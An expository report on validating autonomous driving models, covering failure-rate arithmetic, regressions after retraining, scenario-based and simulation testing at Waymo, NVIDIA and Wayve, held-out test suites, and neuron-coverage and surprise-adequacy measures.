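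None of these studies measured rare, severe failures. Waymo counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had, and the published curve combines all three. A model could therefore fail fewer scenarios by matching the human driver's pace more closely, while colliding as often as before. The training data also contain few severe events. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 5.6 million miles would include about one such crash.

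*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked simulated collisions and road departures separately as the dataset grew. For a model trained by imitation, both rates levelled off at around 20,000 nine-second scenes, or about 50 hours of driving. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached much lower rates with fewer scenes. The team then used simple classifiers called linear probes to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the models' internal activations. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, information about the one vehicle that mattered appeared in the activations too late.

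When Jeon and colleagues corrected a late, mistaken prediction inside a model, its plan shifted towards a safer path, so the error had probably contributed to the original plan. They also removed vehicles from scenes at random, which should make driving easier, but the models drove worse. From more data, the models had evidently learned some habits tied to ordinary traffic, and there is no reason to expect those habits to work in an emergency.

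Developers can at least choose data that covers rare situations. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes further training on real and synthetic recordings of rare events, and reports separate collision rates for work zones, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections. Reporting by category is a clear improvement on a single average, because it shows when a model has improved at intersections but become worse in work zones.

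### Finding and fixing failures one at a time

Waymo and Physical Intelligence also retrain on the failures they find. A simple model shows how much this can reduce the failure rate. Suppose a system has N types of failure, type i occurs at an average rate of r_i per mile, and engineers permanently remove each type the first time they see it. The chance that type i is still unseen after n miles is e^(−r_i·n), so the expected remaining failure rate is the sum of r_i·e^(−r_i·n) over all types.

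Two systems could both start with one failure per 100,000 miles. One could have ten types of failure, each occurring once in a million miles, while the other has a thousand types, each occurring once in 100 million miles.

| Miles driven | Risk remaining, ten common types | Risk remaining, thousand rare types | Rare types found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% | 95 |
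| 100 million | almost none | 37% | 632 |
| 1 billion | almost none | 0.005% | almost all |

A fleet driving four million miles a week covers ten million miles in two and a half weeks. By then the system with common failures has lost nearly all its risk, while the system with rare failures still has 90 per cent of its original risk. Yet engineers have fixed about 95 types of failure in the system with rare failures, compared with ten in the other. A long list of repairs is therefore poor evidence of safety. The same fleet would need almost five years to drive the billion miles that would eliminate the rare types.

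An assessor seldom knows the individual rates, but Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, from software reliability theory, does not require them. For any fixed n, the quantity r·e^(−rn) is largest when r = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n), with e about 2.718. N types of failure can therefore contribute at most N/(e·n) in total, whatever their rates. For ten types after ten million miles, the bound is one failure per 2.7 million miles. For a thousand types it is one per 27,000 miles, which is worse than the system's initial rate and so provides no assurance. After 100 million miles, the bound for the thousand types equals the true remaining rate, because each type's rate is then 1/n, the least favourable value.

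The bound requires a defensible value of N. Nobody can list every way a car might fail on an open road, but there are methods for estimating how many types of failure remain unseen. The bound also assumes that every fix works and adds no new fault. This is a reasonable approximation for a careful change to a few lines of code, but retraining violates both assumptions.

### Fixes that only partly work

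Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to fix one failure. They took digital reconstructions of real streets and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a collision would occur. They then retrained two VLA driving models for five rounds, each time generating more examples of the conditions in which the model still failed. They held out 200 test scenarios, from streets that were not in the training data, and did not use them to make any decisions during the process.

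The share of collision-free predictions on the sealed set rose from 39.0 to 76.5 per cent for the model ReCogDrive and from 26.1 to 57.9 per cent for AutoVLA. But the find-and-fix calculation assumes that engineers need to see a failure only once, and ReCogDrive still had a collision rate of nearly a quarter after training on 2,100 new scenarios aimed at a single type of failure. The models had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but they still braked weakly after the pedestrian appeared.

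These are open-loop results, but Luo and colleagues also report improvements in closed-loop simulation. They also drove a real car past a hidden pedestrian, and safe passages rose from one in five to four in five after retraining. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, a gain at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if retraining had no effect.

A fix can also work for the wrong reason. Each training scenario had a control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left the controls out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4 per cent because the model braked indiscriminately. With the controls included, unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3 per cent. A safety test containing only dangerous scenes would have ranked the model trained without controls first, even though unnecessary sudden stops can cause rear-end crashes.

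### Negative flips and forgetting

The negative flip rate measures regressions directly, as the share of all test cases that the old release handled correctly and the new release gets wrong.

Suppose a developer runs two releases on the same million cases, and the error rate falls from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent, or from 10,000 failures to 8,000. If the old release passed 3,000 of those 8,000 cases, the negative flip rate is 0.3 per cent. The retraining fixed 5,000 cases and broke 3,000, so more than a third of the new release's failures are regressions. The developer could not tell this from the two error rates alone, which would be the same if the retraining had broken nothing, or if it had fixed all 10,000 old failures and introduced 8,000 new ones.

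If the same ratio holds in the find-and-fix calculation, so that every five repairs introduce three new failure types as common as those removed, the exponent shrinks to two-fifths of its former size. After ten million miles, the system with ten common types still has 1.8 per cent of its original risk instead of 0.005 per cent, and the system with a thousand rare types still has 96 per cent. If each repair introduces one new type on average, the expected risk never falls. New failures may also be more severe than the old ones, which a simple count does not measure.

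Training on new examples can weaken an ability the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies are to mix old data into the new training, update only a small part of the network, or penalise large departures from the earlier model. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, argue that these methods reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it, because training still affects the model's behaviour in all situations.

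Luo and colleagues used the first remedy, and they rejected any version whose error on ordinary driving rose by more than 10 per cent. A model can stay within that limit on average and still fail in new places. They also taught the models to stop before the line at stop signs. AutoVLA did so in 89.7 per cent of cases when this training started from the original model, but in only 59.9 per cent when it started from the version already trained on hidden pedestrians. For ReCogDrive the figures were 66.7 and 35.8 per cent. The models largely kept the pedestrian skill, so here preserving one fix made the next one less effective. A fleet operator with hundreds of fixes to make would face this trade-off at every release.

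Guan and Li freeze the original model instead of retraining it, and add a second network that can correct its actions. The combined policy is π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)·δ(s), where s is the state of the car and its surroundings, π is the original policy, δ is the correction, and g is a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). The gate stays closed in every state from which the original policy would remain safe indefinitely. It opens only in states where the original policy would eventually crash but a different action could still bring the car back to safety. When the gate is closed, the combined policy's output is identical to the original policy's, so no flips can occur in those states.

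The edited policy had 48 per cent fewer safety incidents than the original in 1,708 simulated scenarios from the nuPlan dataset. The guarantee is weaker in practice, however, because it assumes that the car and its surroundings move in an exactly predictable way and that the safe states are known. In the implementation, neural networks estimate both sets of states, and a wrong estimate can open the gate where the original policy was fine. Still, this design gives an assessor a boundary to examine between behaviour that may have changed and behaviour that hasn't, which retraining the whole model does not.

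### Targeting catastrophic failures

Most work on severe failures uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. It checks the path a model proposes for the next four seconds against the map and the recorded movements of other road users. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a path scores 0 if the car causes a collision with a moving road user, leaves the drivable area, or departs badly from the intended direction.

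Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, treated a score of zero as a catastrophic failure and tried to reduce the number of zeros. They started with DiffusionDrive, a strong existing planner that scored zero in 653 of the 12,146 test scenes. They retrained it with penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. They also added a step that runs while the car is driving. It generates variations on the planned path, with small changes in heading, speed and lateral position, and selects the one that looks safest given the map and the predicted traffic. The number of zeros fell by 48 per cent, to 340.

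Nearly all of this gain came from keeping the car in the drivable area. Failures to do so fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The path selection needs an accurate map and the car's precise position on it, so it would help least where the map is out of date, such as in a new construction zone. Sural and Rajkumar do not report how much of the gain came from retraining and how much from the path selection, so the result is only partial evidence that further training removes severe failures.

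It is also unclear whether DriveSafer failed in any scenes that DiffusionDrive had handled. Sural and Rajkumar say that 313 scenes rose from zero to a positive score, which is exactly the difference between 653 and 340. If this is literally true, DriveSafer introduced no new catastrophic failures. But they may have simply subtracted one total from the other, and they publish no scene-by-scene comparison to check against.

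*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) relies on training alone. The team ran a four-billion-parameter VLA model on the benchmark's training scenes and collected the cases in which it collided or left the road. For each case, the simulator supplied a diagnosis, such as when the collision occurred and with what. The team then searched a bank of human driving for a path that was safe in that scene and close to the one the model had proposed. They trained the model on these diagnoses and safe paths, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that always ranks a safe path above an unsafe one. None of these stages used the test scenes.

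The overall score on the test scenes rose from 87.7 to 91.7. As with DriveSafer, the safety gain was mainly in staying on the road, where the score rose from 95.8 to 98.2. The collision score went from 98.6 to 98.7. Sun and colleagues do not count newly failing scenes either. On an extended set of measures, RefineDrive scored below most of the other systems for lane keeping and for driving in the correct direction. Without the original model's scores on those measures, it is unclear whether the retraining caused this.

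Two of their comparisons bear on regressions. Correcting a failed path with the nearest safe alternative worked better than replacing it with what the human driver had done in that scene, with overall scores of 88.6 and 88.2 before reinforcement learning. The human paths were slightly better driving on average, so the advantage may have come from changing less of the model's behaviour. In the other comparison, rewarding the benchmark's overall score directly raised that score from 88.6 to 91.1, mostly because the model made faster progress along its route. But the collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2, which increased the shortfall from a perfect collision score by almost 40 per cent.

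A model's own failures can also be hard to collect. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, sampled eight paths from their planner for the same scene, the paths differed by only two centimetres on average. So they searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that passed within a metre of the human driver's path but failed the safety check, and trained the planner to avoid them. The retrained planner's extended NAVSIM score was 93.3 on the ordinary test scenes, slightly above the best earlier system, so routine driving did not suffer on average. Its score on the benchmark's hard scenes was 40.4.

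## Scenario tests in simulation and on test tracks

NAVSIM's hard scenes are one example of a wider practice. Developers can describe a dangerous situation in advance and run each release through it, in a simulator or on a closed track, rather than wait for a car to meet it. Engineers use the term "scenario" for such a description with parameters they can vary. Every release can face exactly the same situation, which never happens on the road.

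### From a sentence to a test case

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduced three levels of detail for describing scenarios, which ISO and United Nations documents have since adopted. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car". A logical scenario expresses that sentence as parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value from its range.

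| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 15 to 40 mph | 25 mph |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.5 to 3 metres per second | 1.5 metres per second |
| Distance to the pedestrian on emerging | 5 to 50 metres | 18 metres |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 0.3 to 2 metres | 1 metre |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | Dusk |

Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 25 miles per hour it needs 14.5 metres to stop, so it passes this concrete scenario with 3.5 metres to spare. From 35 miles per hour it needs about 25 metres and cannot stop in time, a failure that a tester who ran only the slower version would miss.

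Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. It becomes a test case when engineers add pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. One criterion might be that the car doesn't touch anyone, or that it does at least as well as an attentive human would.

The term "concrete" is confusing because it can refer to two kinds of scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix attributes, such as the pedestrian's starting speed, from scenarios that fix everyone's full trajectory. Two simulators can produce different encounters from the same description if it fixes only the attributes. Fixing the trajectories makes the encounter repeatable, but the pedestrian then cannot react to the car, for example by jumping back when it brakes.

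Testing ten values for each of five parameters takes 100,000 concrete scenarios, and with ten parameters it takes ten billion. Developers therefore have to choose which situations to include and which values to test.

### Where scenarios come from

Expert lists are the most systematic source of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a vocabulary of road users, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. Engineers combine these terms into scenarios, so the list misses any scenario that needs a term the vocabulary lacks. They discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. They then add complications such as a steep slope, a low sun or an obstructed view.

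Federal crash databases draw on police reports and later investigations, so they have little detail about the seconds before impact and omit many minor collisions. Waymo fills some of these gaps with dashcam footage and with studies that record volunteers' everyday driving. Because all of these sources record what people have done, they are useful for learning what other drivers will do around a robotaxi but are a poor guide to mistakes that only a machine would make.

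Fleet logs supply scenarios from the roads where the car will drive. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can pick out concrete scenarios from a recorded drive and assign each one to a logical scenario, creating a new one if none fits. Real emergencies are rare in these logs too, which is one reason developers use generative models to produce scenes nobody has recorded.

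### Estimating a rare failure rate

To estimate how often the car would fail in traffic, engineers need both the results of scenario tests and p(x), the probability that traffic produces the concrete scenario x. The direct method is to draw N scenarios from p, run them all and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is P, the standard error of this estimate is √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(PN) when P is small.

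A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires PN = 100, or about 100 observed failures. If the car fails in one encounter per million, that takes 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, they would take one machine 32 years or a thousand machines 12 days, and developers would have to repeat them for the next release.

Importance sampling reaches the same estimate with far fewer runs. It draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then corrects for having done so. Let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. Then

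P = Σ I(x)·p(x) = Σ I(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·q(x)

where q is a different distribution, chosen by the engineers. The right-hand side is the average of I(x)·p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. So the engineers draw from q and count each failure not as 1 but as its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

For example, suppose pedestrians step out very close to the car in one encounter per 100,000, and the car fails in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The failure probability is then one in a million. If q makes half of all runs close step-outs, each close step-out has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. About 5 per cent of runs fail, so the estimated failure probability is 0.05 × 0.00002, which is again one in a million. Estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent takes only about 1,900 runs.

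This works only if q covers every region where the car can fail. Suppose the car also fails in 30 per cent of encounters with scooters riding the wrong way, and these encounters are as rare as the close step-outs. The true failure probability is then four in a million. If q leaves out wrong-way scooters, the estimate still settles at one in a million, with a small error bar that makes it look reliable.

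A common safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimate is correct on average. But scooters now appear in one run per million, so a test of 1,900 runs has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. If the car failed in that one run, the estimate would rise to more than a thousand times the true value.

Retraining makes this problem worse. Engineers usually design q around known failures from earlier releases. A regression can create a new failure region that the old q rarely samples. The test would still run quickly and give a narrow error bar, but its estimate would be wrong.

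### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failure regions without knowing in advance where they are. Kochenderfer and colleagues presented a version for self-driving cars in 2018. A reinforcement learning agent controls the car's surroundings instead of the car. At each time step it chooses disturbances, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or the error in the car's sensors, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability of that choice. If the run ends without a collision, the agent receives a large penalty that grows with how far the car was from hitting the pedestrian. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring run is the most probable sequence of events that ends in a collision.

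The probability term matters because a search without it tends to find extreme conditions. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes an early experiment in which the agent learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception software and left it stationary in the middle of a drive. That result is useful only if the car's operational design domain includes such fog. A search also produces examples of failures rather than a failure rate. If it finds none, the car may be safe or the agent may have searched badly.

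*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) combines searching for dangerous situations with estimating the crash rate. The simulated drivers around the car behave naturally most of the time and occasionally do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A neural network learns when they should do this, and importance weights correct the crash rate for the added danger.

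Long drives are difficult for importance sampling because the weights multiply. Suppose a real driver cuts in at a given moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the simulated driver does so with probability 1 in 10. A cut-in has a weight of 0.001, while each moment without one has a weight of 1.11. After a hundred uneventful moments, the weight of the drive is about 37,000, and a few such drives can dominate the estimate. Testers can avoid this by changing the simulated drivers' behaviour only at the few moments when a crash is possible. Training has a similar problem, since most moments of driving are irrelevant to crashes. Dense reinforcement learning deletes them from the training data and joins the remaining critical moments together.

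The number of runs the method saves depends on the car under test, because a manoeuvre that makes one driving model fail may be harmless to another. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build test environments that adapt to the vehicle. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses sparse feedback differently, by giving a driving model a continuous measure of the risk around it as it learns.

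### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Adaptive methods may give each software release different scenarios, which makes it hard for a developer that releases often to tell whether a new version is better. Kusano and colleagues give this as a reason for using a fixed library of scenarios in Waymo's collision avoidance tests, and they leave the search for unknown failures to other methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists collision avoidance testing as one of several programmes, alongside tests of basic driving skills.

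The library covers emergencies in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve to avoid a crash. It does not cover sensor failures. For the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the library held over 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists and the rest involving vehicles.

The benchmark is a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model's response time is a linear function of how long the surprising event takes to develop, fitted to recordings of real drivers. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering the intercept of that line, and does so for pedestrians and cyclists. In each scenario, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right as separate attempts, and counts only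 the best result. This is a demanding standard, because real drivers get only one attempt and don't always watch the road.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the car must have no more collisions than the model, and no more serious collisions. Judging each group separately prevents good results with cars from making up for bad ones with cyclists. An injury model estimates the risk of severe injury from the physics of the impact. A collision counts as serious if that risk is at least 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 10 per cent for most people outside a vehicle, or 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians.

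Waymo mostly avoids scenarios that the human model always passes or always fails, to keep the comparison informative. Its engineers vary the model's response time, check whether the failure rate in each group changes by a statistically significant amount, and add scenarios if it does not. The tests show how the car compares with an attentive driver in difficult moments, but they cannot produce a crash rate because the engineers do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

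The car met the criteria in every group. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the collision counts behind that result, so outsiders cannot see whether the car passed narrowly or easily.

Waymo is more open about the gaps in its scenario library. Before the driverless launch, it reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to someone else's action. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but a quarter is a high proportion for a library that engineers had already extended for the new cities.

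Waymo also found that the new release did worse than the old one in one group of pedestrian crossings. It braked early and hard where the old release had braked lightly and passed close by, and as a result it hit more simulated pedestrians. Relative to the human model, the difference was one collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing. The decision may well have been right, but it rested on engineers' judgement after the group had passed the test, and on a real road the new release could hit a pedestrian whom the old one would have missed.

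### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in the part of Arizona where Waymo then operated and simulated how the Waymo Driver would have behaved in them. They also tested the same human model, NIEON, on these crashes. According to Kusano and colleagues, NIEON prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This supports its use as a benchmark, since a car that only matched it would prevent most of the harm in such crashes.

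Reconstructions have the advantage that Waymo did not invent the situations. But human drivers handled every case in the sample badly, so it includes few situations that people handle easily and a trained model might not, such as a closed freeway lane.

### Learned world models

For the 2022 tests, Waymo recorded sensor data on a test track, where staff drove the other vehicles and mannequins stood in for people at risk. Engineers then changed positions and speeds in the recordings to make the encounters more dangerous. They built fully synthetic scenes for cases too hazardous or awkward to stage. World models could greatly increase the number of synthetic scenes. A world model is a neural network that uses recent images and the car's latest action to generate what the sensors would detect next.

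The main alternative is neural reconstruction, which rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and renders it from new viewpoints. Its images degrade as the car moves away from the recorded route, for example when it swerves. Waymo says its World Model, announced in February 2026, stays realistic on routes nobody drove. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model, to produce both lidar and camera data. Its demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac, and it can convert dashcam video into a scene as a Waymo car's sensors would record it. The announcement doesn't include measurements of how closely the simulated results match real ones.

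Wayve, a British developer, launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters and ten times the training data of its predecessor. It can show the same scene from the camera positions of different vehicles, which helps a company that supplies several carmakers. Wayve claims that results in early studies closely mirror real driving, but James gives no figures. In a project funded by the British government, Wayve and the University of Warwick aim to find out whether such models are valid for safety evaluation.

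NVIDIA has published more detail about OmniDreams, a world model it trained further on 21,000 hours of driving. The driving model proposes a path, a simulation program called AlpaSim moves the car and the traffic, and OmniDreams generates the next camera images. According to the technical report, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the images arrive in chunks of eight frames for one camera or sixteen for several. Within a chunk, the car and everyone around it cannot change their planned paths. At 30 frames per second, eight frames last about 0.27 seconds. A car at 25 miles per hour covers three metres in that time, and the car in the parked-van scenario had only 3.5 metres to spare.

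### Checking a simulator against reality

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on a track. Waymo did this with about 70 scenarios before each driverless launch. It required at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, and required the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real car in most runs, so that the simulator would be more likely to overstate danger than understate it.

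The check is useful, but it covered only collisions with soft targets, because nobody can safely let a test car hit another vehicle, and 52 per cent of the library involved vehicles. Comparing totals can also hide errors, since a false collision in one scenario can cancel out a missed collision in another. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software, collision scores in a group typically changed by no more than 1.5 per cent of its scenarios. For a group of average size, that is five or six scenarios, so a regression affecting only two or three would be hard to distinguish from noise.

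To check the generated images, NVIDIA ran standard detectors on 1,000 clips kept out of training and looked at whether vehicles and lane lines appeared where the simulator had put them. To test whether OmniDreams ranks driving models in the right order, it ran four models through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator. The models ranked in the same order by total incidents in both simulators.

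NVIDIA writes that the ultimate test of a simulator is whether it ranks models as the real world would, but this experiment compared two simulators with each other. Three of the four entries were the same driving model with four, two and one cameras, so most of the ranking was easy to predict. A correct ranking is also not enough for a safety case, because two simulators could rank releases in the same order while both underestimate how often the better one crashes.

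Other validation work has the same limitation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests planners on real images plus synthetic views prepared in advance, and its scores for 83 planners correlated strongly with those from closed-loop simulation. The method is therefore a good substitute for a simulator and needs less computation, but its scores are not evidence of how planners perform on the road. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) gives laboratories a shared simulator for comparing driving models, which does not address this limitation. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

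### When the simulator and the driver share a blind spot

A simulator trained on the same data as the driving model may be wrong in the same situations where the driving model is weak. Suppose the driving model mishandles 10 per cent of rare situations, the simulator misrepresents 10 per cent, and testing always misses a failure when the simulator misrepresents the situation. Testing then misses failures in 1 per cent of rare situations if the two sets of errors are unrelated, but in 10 per cent if both come from the same missing recordings.

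Waymo's Driver and Simulator both derive from its Foundation Model, and Waymo runs its large-scale tests on smaller, faster versions of the simulator, which could lose further detail. NVIDIA has gone further by turning OmniDreams itself into a driving model. In NuRec, a separate simulator, this model collided in 4.2 per cent of 574 scenes, compared with 6.9 per cent for a much larger NVIDIA model. NVIDIA left out scenes on which the new model had trained. Testing it inside OmniDreams would have given much weaker evidence, because it would have been driving in scenes generated by the model it was made from.

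Waymo partly addresses this by using Genie 3, which learned from a vast range of video outside Waymo's fleet and can depict an elephant even if no Waymo car has met one. But Waymo trained the model to produce lidar data for its own hardware, so if the fleet has never scanned an elephant, the simulated laser returns are an extrapolation. Guan and colleagues warn that world models used for planning can be miscalibrated in rare cases, and recommend checking their predictions in those cases specifically. The same check makes sense for simulators. A developer could physically reproduce a sample of rare scenes, with real objects and sensors, and compare the recordings with the world model's output.

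### Test cases that enter training

When a release fails a scenario, training on that scenario may fix the failure, but a pass no longer shows how the model handles new situations. The same is true of the evaluation recordings that Physical Intelligence trained on. The scenario is still worth keeping as a regression test, because a later release that fails it has lost an ability that an earlier release had.

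Near-copies cause the same problem. If the training set contains the parked-van scenario at 25 miles per hour and 18 metres, a test at 26 miles per hour and the same distance adds little. The developer needs to hold back whole streets or whole logical scenarios, rather than single parameter values. Luo and colleagues held back whole streets when they sealed their 200 hidden-pedestrian tests.

A test set can also lose its independence without entering the training data. Suppose a team tests twenty candidate releases on 1,000 scenarios, and each candidate's true failure rate is 5 per cent. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best one will, by luck, fail only about 3.7 per cent of the scenarios. If the team picks that candidate and publishes its score, it will understate the risk by a quarter, even though no model trained on a test scenario. Waymo's fixed library could lose its independence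 this way, since Kusano and colleagues say engineers can also use it to test individual software changes during development. They do not say whether Waymo keeps the library's scenarios out of the Driver's training data.

The best response is to keep two suites of scenarios. The first is a regression suite, which engineers can run as often as they like and to which they add every known failure. A separate team holds the second suite, runs it only on a final candidate, and replaces scenarios as their results influence development. Incidents that happen after the training data is frozen make good replacements because the model cannot have been trained on them.

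For rare failures, this uses up scarce examples that the model could otherwise learn from. By the 3/n rule, a release must pass about 300 independent held-out scenarios of one type to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails fewer than 1 per cent of them. Luo and colleagues' 200 scenarios could at best have shown a failure rate below 1.5 per cent. Few developers will have 300 real recordings of the same rare emergency to spare, so most held-out cases will have to be synthetic, and the result will be only as reliable as the simulator that generated them.

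## Measuring how much has been tested

Testing a release on held-out scenarios shows how it handles them, but not how much of its future driving they represent. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, inputs or conditions that testing has exercised. Programmers have long measured it for code by recording which lines and branches run during testing. If a bug is in a branch that no test has entered, the coverage report lists that branch as untested, and a tester can write a test for it.

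A neural network's code has almost no branches. It multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and repeats this layer by layer, so it runs nearly the same code for an empty road as for a child in front of the car. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code in most of the systems tested. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a network, such as the code that reads the sensors, but it shows almost nothing about what the network has learned.

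### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it outputs a number for each input. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

Single inputs that ran all of a network's code activated fewer than 10 per cent of its neurons. The tool DeepXplore altered images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If one network steered left and the others right, at least one was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the images. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the tool darkened the image slightly.

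The tool was also searching for disagreements, so what it found is weak evidence that coverage itself exposes faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered to cause an error, is the more likely explanation. A high score can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and that faults still remain at that point.

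In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether test suites with higher neuron coverage caused more errors. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial images so that the images would also activate more neurons. They then built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from a car's camera. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Images that raised coverage also tended to look less natural.

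A developer who generates tests to raise neuron coverage could easily end up with a worse set of tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, however, and the errors in their study were responses to doctored images, not to ordinary traffic.

The main later defence of neuron coverage was *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which proposed a measure called NLC. Older measures apply a threshold to each neuron separately, so they ignore how strongly it responds and how its response varies with those of its neighbours. NLC averages the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons in a layer, then adds these averages across layers. Its developers reported that it outperformed the older measures.

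Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The NLC developers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues add that the field still lacks the comprehensive benchmark of real faults needed to settle which measure is best.

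### Distance from the training data

Two of the critics had earlier developed their own measure. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) compare the network's internal response to a test input with its responses to the training data. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list, called the activation trace, and estimate f(x), the density of training traces around the trace for test input x. The input's surprise is −log f(x), so a tenfold drop in density adds about 2.3 to the surprise.

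A second version, for networks that sort inputs into classes, takes the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class and divides it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If the distances are 6 and 3, the surprise is 2. This version does not suit a model that outputs a steering angle, because steering angles have no classes.

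To measure surprise coverage, testers divide the range of surprise scores from zero to an upper limit into equal bands and calculate the share of bands that contain at least one test input. They have to choose the limit because inputs can be arbitrarily strange, and very strange ones may have nothing to do with driving. A highly surprising input also doesn't necessarily make the system fail.

The measure may be more useful for choosing training data. In the original experiments, retraining on inputs with a broad range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5 per cent. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review with the camera maker Axis Communications, reports that the calculation did not scale to the company's dataset, but that one Axis team explored using the measure to guide what data to collect next.

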